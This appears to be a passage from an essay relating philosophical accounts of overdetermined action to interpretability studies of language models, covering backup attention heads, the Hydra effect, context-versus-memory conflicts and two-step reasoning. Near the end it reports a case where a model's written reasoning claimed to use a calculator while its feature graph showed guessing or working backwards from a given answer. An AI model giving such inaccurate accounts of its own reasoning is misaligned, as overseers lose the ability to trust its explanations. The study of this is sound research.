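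A stored fact can be removed most cleanly when the model writes it to memory while reading. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a network that adds five facts together in one list of numbers. To erase one fact, the researchers recomputed exactly what it had added to the list and subtracted that. Accuracy on the erased fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, about chance, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1%. Facts can therefore be removed cleanly even when they share every number in the list, as these five did. But the method works because we can recompute each fact's contribution from the text, which we cannot do for a belief shaped by years of training.

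### Attributing a particular belief to a network

Before asking whether a belief caused an action, we need reason to think that some state of the network is that belief. Chalmers points out that finding which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active might represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the system treats what it represents as a goal, as true, or only as a supposition.

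Most theories of what mental states represent rely on one or both of two conditions. For a state to represent that the assistant is at the office, the *information* condition requires that it occur, under the right circumstances, when he is there. The *use* condition requires that it lead to behaviour that makes sense given that he is there. Chalmers notes that many philosophers think neither condition is enough alone. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on the use condition, because it identifies a state by its effect on the answer. It tests one fact at a time, and in its present form does not apply to goals.

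Alice may stay at home if we remove either her wish to see her assistant or her belief that he is at the office, so her staying at home does not show which kind of attitude we removed. Sehon's test would distinguish the two, because if she came to believe that he was in the library but still wanted to see him, she would go there.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a long-term project to build a system that records another system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. No log could list them all, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it, so a log might cover only the occurrent attitudes, those active at the time. He does not think the recorded system has to be built around separate beliefs, and he allows looser "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have.

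A log of this kind for Monday might show that Alice wanted to see her assistant, wanted to send e-mail, and believed she could do both at the office, but it would not show why she went. To show that, we would need what Chalmers calls *reason logging*, which adds a link from one attitude to another whenever the first plays a substantial role in forming the second. To add those links for Alice, we would still have to decide whether a wish that was active but not necessary for her trip played a substantial role in it.

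## What has been found in networks with two routes to the same output?

Researchers usually change one component of a network at a time and record how much the output changes, which makes it hard to notice that two components might both have played a part. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that such tests systematically miss causes that are each sufficient for the output. A researcher who removed Alice's two reasons for her trip one at a time would likewise conclude that neither mattered.

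In one of Mueller's examples, two units feed a third, which makes the network more likely to output the names of countries. One of the two responds to words about geography and the other to words about politics. Either can bring the third unit close to its maximum activation, so when both are active, removing one has little effect. A researcher who removes units one at a time and tests only a narrow set of questions about countries might therefore miss both.

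Engineers can delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without much loss of performance. Mueller takes this as evidence that redundancy is very common. But he adds that when several components have the same effect, their effects usually add up, so removing one still measurably lowers the output. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a case in a large language model where several components were active at once and each was enough on its own to produce the output. The examples he could cite were of pre-emption.

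### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the correct name (here, "Mary") in 99.3% of cases. It has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier words to the current one.

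Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, the *name movers*, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled all three at once, by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about other people, the model's preference for "Mary", measured by the difference between its scores for the two names, fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and they named the eight most influential of these *backup name movers*.

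This resembles the case of Suzy and Billy, and Wang and colleagues had already run something close to the test that tells the two apart. They found the name movers by changing each head's output only along its direct path to the answer, while the other heads kept their original values. With the backups held fixed, changing a name mover clearly lowered the model's preference for "Mary", so the name movers were actual causes of the answer. Wang and colleagues say that the backups do not normally move the name to the output, but four of the eight behaved much like name movers even before the knockout. The data therefore support pre-emption, though perhaps not a clean case of it.

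Part of the same mechanism has two routes that work together. To copy "Mary", the name movers must avoid "John", and two signals steer them away from it. One identifies the name to avoid and the other its position in the sentence. The researchers constructed cases in which only one signal was reversed, and found that both mattered but position mattered more.

A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a remembered fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with the output those heads gave on other prompts. In what they called the Hydra effect, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the correct answer.

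They explain the effect with a small model. Let u be the input, x the output of the first component and y the final output:

y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

In a normal run x = u, so f is 0 and y = u. If we set x to 0, f becomes u and y is still u, so x seems to make no difference. But if we set x to 0 and hold f at its normal value of 0, y falls to 0. McGrath and colleagues call this second calculation a *direct effect*, and Halpern's definition identifies Suzy's throw as a cause in the same way.

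In the real network, two changes partly compensated for the missing layer. Later attention layers increased their support for the answer, and late blocks of hidden units, which normally reduce support for the leading answer, reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of what the removal took away. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation. But almost all of the compensation at that layer came from the hidden units' weaker opposition, which is more like weakening a reason against the answer than like a backup reason taking over.

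The model in the 2023 study had backups even though it was trained without *dropout*, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of backups, can't be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the parts that compensate when that layer is removed, and suggested that theories of actual causation might help. On Halpern's definition, being ready to produce the original answer doesn't make the compensating parts causes of it. But the compensating layers were sometimes already contributing before the removal, and that contribution still counts. In some of these cases, then, they may have made a smaller contribution to the original answer while also serving as a backup.

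In both studies, the two routes carry the same information. If one set of heads copies "Mary" and another would have copied it from the same place, the model is more like Alice with one reason and a spare way of acting on it than Alice with two reasons.

### Layers that cancel one another

Newer work complicates the practice of holding a backup fixed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it wrote, even when nothing has been removed from the network. The similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers, on a scale from −1 (exact opposites) to 1, averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted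 its correction.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers producing candidate features, some of which the next layer removes. If they are right, a state that represents Alice's e-mail could be active in one layer but have almost no effect on her trip, because the next layer removes it.

Correction by later layers also affects what a direct effect measures. Suppose one layer adds 1.0 to the score for "go" and the next responds by subtracting 0.3, leaving 0.7. If we remove the first layer and hold the second fixed, the second still subtracts 0.3, although there is now nothing to correct, and the score falls to −0.3, a drop of 1.0. If we remove the first layer and let the second respond, the score falls to 0, a drop of 0.7. The first test measures what the layer wrote, and the second measures how much of that remained after the next layer's response. Someone asking how much a reason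 contributed to an action could reasonably want either number.

### Continuing a numbered list

Two mechanisms that seem to be alternatives may be stages of one process. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) examined how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. Its method breaks a network's activations into many *features* and then measures which of them affect the next word. Each feature is a direction that is active on only a few inputs and is often easy to interpret.

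Suppose the text contains "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", and ends with "Chapter". The model predicts "4", and the researchers found two mechanisms behind this prediction. One is general and advances a number or letter to the next in order. The other consists of several narrow copying features, each of which detects that a particular item, such as "3", followed the same word earlier.

Copying and counting on by one produced "4" jointly, and neither would have been enough alone. Copying by itself would produce "3", and counting on by one requires a number to start from. The paper reports that the two combine in layer 5 to form features that specifically turn "3" into "4". They are related more like Alice's wish to see her assistant and her belief that he is at the office than like her two reasons.

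The original analysis of this case kept only features that affected the final answer, so nothing seemed to activate the general counting feature. Mueller looked for what activated it and found two parallel chains. One led from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of increasing sequences, and the other led from detectors of commas to detectors of commas in lists of numbers.

He explains such gaps with an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. So dependence does not always pass along a chain. Likewise, showing that a stored belief produced a thought, and that the thought produced an action, does not establish that the action depended on the belief.

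The same paper found a better example of separate routes in how Pythia-70M predicts the word "to". One mechanism recognises words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to". The other recognises objects that can come before "to", as in "They asked us to". Both influence the final layer without fully merging. But they mostly respond to different sentences, so while this shows that the model has two ways of predicting "to", it doesn't show that both were available for the same sentence and only one operated.

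### Two grounds for calling someone a nurse

*Sparse Feature Circuits* also contains an experiment that comes closer to overdetermination, although its purpose was to remove a bias. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in both professions.

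They also inspected 67 features that affected the classifier's answers, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those 55 off. Many of the 55 responded to names, pronouns or other words associated with gender. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Classifier | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Correct when both grounds agree | Follows profession when they conflict |
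|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |

When profession and gender conflicted, the original classifier followed gender about three times out of four, so gender usually outweighed the evidence about profession and would presumably have been enough on its own. With the irrelevant features turned off, the classifier still gave the right answer for 92.5% of the people whose gender and profession agreed, so profession was usually enough too. The classifier adds up weighted activations, so gender and profession could both contribute at once.

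For most female nurses, then, the best reading is that gender and profession both contributed, gender more strongly, and that either alone would have been enough. This is an inference from groups of biographies, so it does not establish what happened for any particular nurse, and the two grounds may have interacted earlier, inside the language model. But the experiment shows that when two influences that ordinarily favour the same answer are made to conflict, the result can reveal their relative strength.

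### A fact in the prompt against a remembered fact

A language model can answer a question using something it learned in training or something in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) made these two sources conflict, using prompts that stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 such prompts by combining 248 countries with wrong capitals.

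Pythia-1.4b, a larger relative of Pythia-70M, gave the prompt's answer 26% of the time and the remembered one 43% of the time. It was more likely to give the remembered capital for countries that appeared more often in the training text. The researchers then looked for attention heads that consistently favoured one answer, and found one that favoured remembered capitals. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the prompt's answers to 86.2% and reduced remembered answers to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised remembered answers only to 50%.

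This suggests that the two facts reach the answer partly by different routes. But multiplying a head's output by a negative number makes the head push against the answer it used to support, rather than just switching it off. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control which fact wins, but is weaker evidence of how much the head contributed when nobody interfered. The effect was also limited to geography. On a collection of facts from many fields, the same change made both the prompt's answers and the remembered ones less frequent.

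Because the two facts support different answers, the answer usually shows which one the model used. Alice's reasons both favor going to the office, so the closer comparison is giving a model that already knows the capital of Poland is Warsaw a prompt that correctly states this. The model could then get the answer from either source.

*From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) compared how Llama-2, with seven billion weights, recalls known facts with and without a supporting passage in the prompt. It used causal tracing, which corrupts an input and then restores single states. Restoring the states of the blocks of hidden units at the subject's name had an average effect of 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375 with one. The paper concludes that the model barely uses its memory when the prompt supplies context.

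This test is better than simple removal for cases where either route would be enough on its own, because it corrupts both the passage and the name, then restores only the memory route. If the model had recalled the fact while also reading the passage, restoring that route should have recovered much of the answer. It did not, which suggests that the model relied mostly on the passage and very little on memory. But the comparison covers only 50 examples, and restoring a single state may be less effective here because corrupting a whole passage damages more of the input than corrupting a name.

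*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points to a gap in research on directions in a model's activations that predict whether it will follow the prompt or its memory. Pushing the activations along these directions can change which it follows, and one earlier study calls such a direction a "knob". But it remains open whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. The same doubt arose about the dormant pathways that swaps can activate.

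### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a case where both routes lead to the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or by a shortcut, such as having memorised a similar sentence. The researchers report that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists" with the shortcut in the model.

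Researchers first trained a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model and used it to draw a graph of which features influenced which others. Because the graph describes the replacement, they tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the features for "Dallas" weakened those for "Texas" and left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something that was not a capital.

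"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a test on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers replaced the features for Texas with the features for California from a prompt about Oakland, and left the rest of the prompt alone. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so the intermediate step of identifying the state affected the answer.

The swap does not show how much the shortcut contributed. If the shortcut leads straight from Dallas to Austin, it presumably still promoted "Austin" during the swap. The model answered "Sacramento" anyway, but the researchers had chosen how strongly to activate the features that promoted that answer. The shortcut might have been too weak to produce "Austin" alone, or strong enough to do so when nothing opposed it. Suppressing "Dallas" cannot distinguish these possibilities either, since both routes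 begin there.

So there is good evidence that the two-step route was active and could determine the answer. The graph supports the claim that the shortcut was active too, and if the graph is right, this was not a simple case of pre-emption. The data do not settle whether either route alone would have been enough to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs simplify the model considerably and gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

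This is still the best of these cases as an example of stored beliefs at work. The two-step route needs the information that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, while the shortcut needs only some association between Dallas and Austin. A person could reach the answer either way, and we would understand what it meant to ask which way she had used.

### Two sufficient reasons of unequal strength

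In most of these cases, the influences differ in size. Suppose Alice's network adds up the contributions of her two reasons, and she goes if the total exceeds 0.5. On Monday her wish to see her assistant contributes 0.9 and her wish to send e-mail contributes 0.55, so either would be enough alone, but the first is stronger.

Suppose too that the network's probability of going is 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (total − 0.5))), which is 50% when the total is at the threshold.

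| Reasons present | Total | Does she go? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.45 | Yes | 99.99% |
| Assistant only | 0.90 | Yes | 98.2% |
| E-mail only | 0.55 | Yes | 62.2% |
| Neither | 0 | No | 0.7% |

The 2015 definition of an actual cause treats the two reasons as equal parts of a joint cause. Intuitively, though, she went mainly to see her assistant. If a neighbour asked why she went, she might mention only him, but it would be wrong to say that the e-mail played no part in her decision.

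An experiment could easily lead a researcher to that wrong conclusion. Removing the e-mail lowers the probability by only 1.8 percentage points, while removing the assistant lowers it by 37.7. A researcher who counted only effects above 5 points would report that Alice went only because of the assistant. If we start from a day with neither reason, adding the e-mail raises the probability by 61.6 points and adding the assistant raises it by 97.5. The contributions are the same in both experiments, but their effects differ depending on how close the total already is to the point where the probability levels off.

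Mueller notes that researchers often measure effects on a continuous scale and then count a component as a cause if its effect exceeds an arbitrary threshold. In this example, the threshold and the direction of the test can determine whether the answer is "only the assistant" or "both".

We can still distinguish this case from true pre-emption by removing the assistant while holding the e-mail's contribution at its value on Monday. She goes if that value was 0.55, but stays at home if it was 0 because the assistant had blocked the e-mail.

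If the e-mail contributes only a little, such as 0.05, no experiment can settle whether that is enough for her to have acted on it. The e-mail favored going to the office, but it could not have sent her there by itself, and she would have gone without it. Someone might say that she acted on it slightly, or that she did not act on it at all. In a network that adds up influences, each reason's contribution has a definite size. But few contributions will be exactly zero, so almost everything plays some part, which makes the principle of individual efficacy hard to apply. Common sense seems to require a contribution large enough to matter, but it does not specify how large that is.

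### Whether a model's own explanation fits

We could also ask the network why it gave its answer. People are often wrong about what influenced them, and there is some evidence that language models are too. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a report on Anthropic's 2025 research, Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning on one maths problem described using a calculator, while the graph of its features indicated that it had guessed. When the prompt included an expected solution, the graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from it. These are a few examples from one model, and they concern how it reached an answer rather than which of two good grounds it relied on. When both grounds are available, a plausible explanation would be especially weak evidence of which one the network used, because it could name either and sound right.

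### Mechanisms, facts and reasons

In these experiments, the name movers are mechanisms that copy a word, the remembered capital is a recalled fact that competes with a sentence in the prompt, and gender and profession are competing grounds for a classification. None of these routes is a reason of the kind Alice has, and completing a sentence is at best loosely similar to going to the office.

None of the studies discussed here gave a network two reasons for the same action, checked that each was enough on its own, and then tested which one it acted on when both were present. Li and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2-small had the right logical structure but did not include the last step. The 2022 and 2023 studies of backups went further in one respect by measuring a component's effect while holding other components at the values they had on that input. The backups they found were other ways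 of producing the same word.
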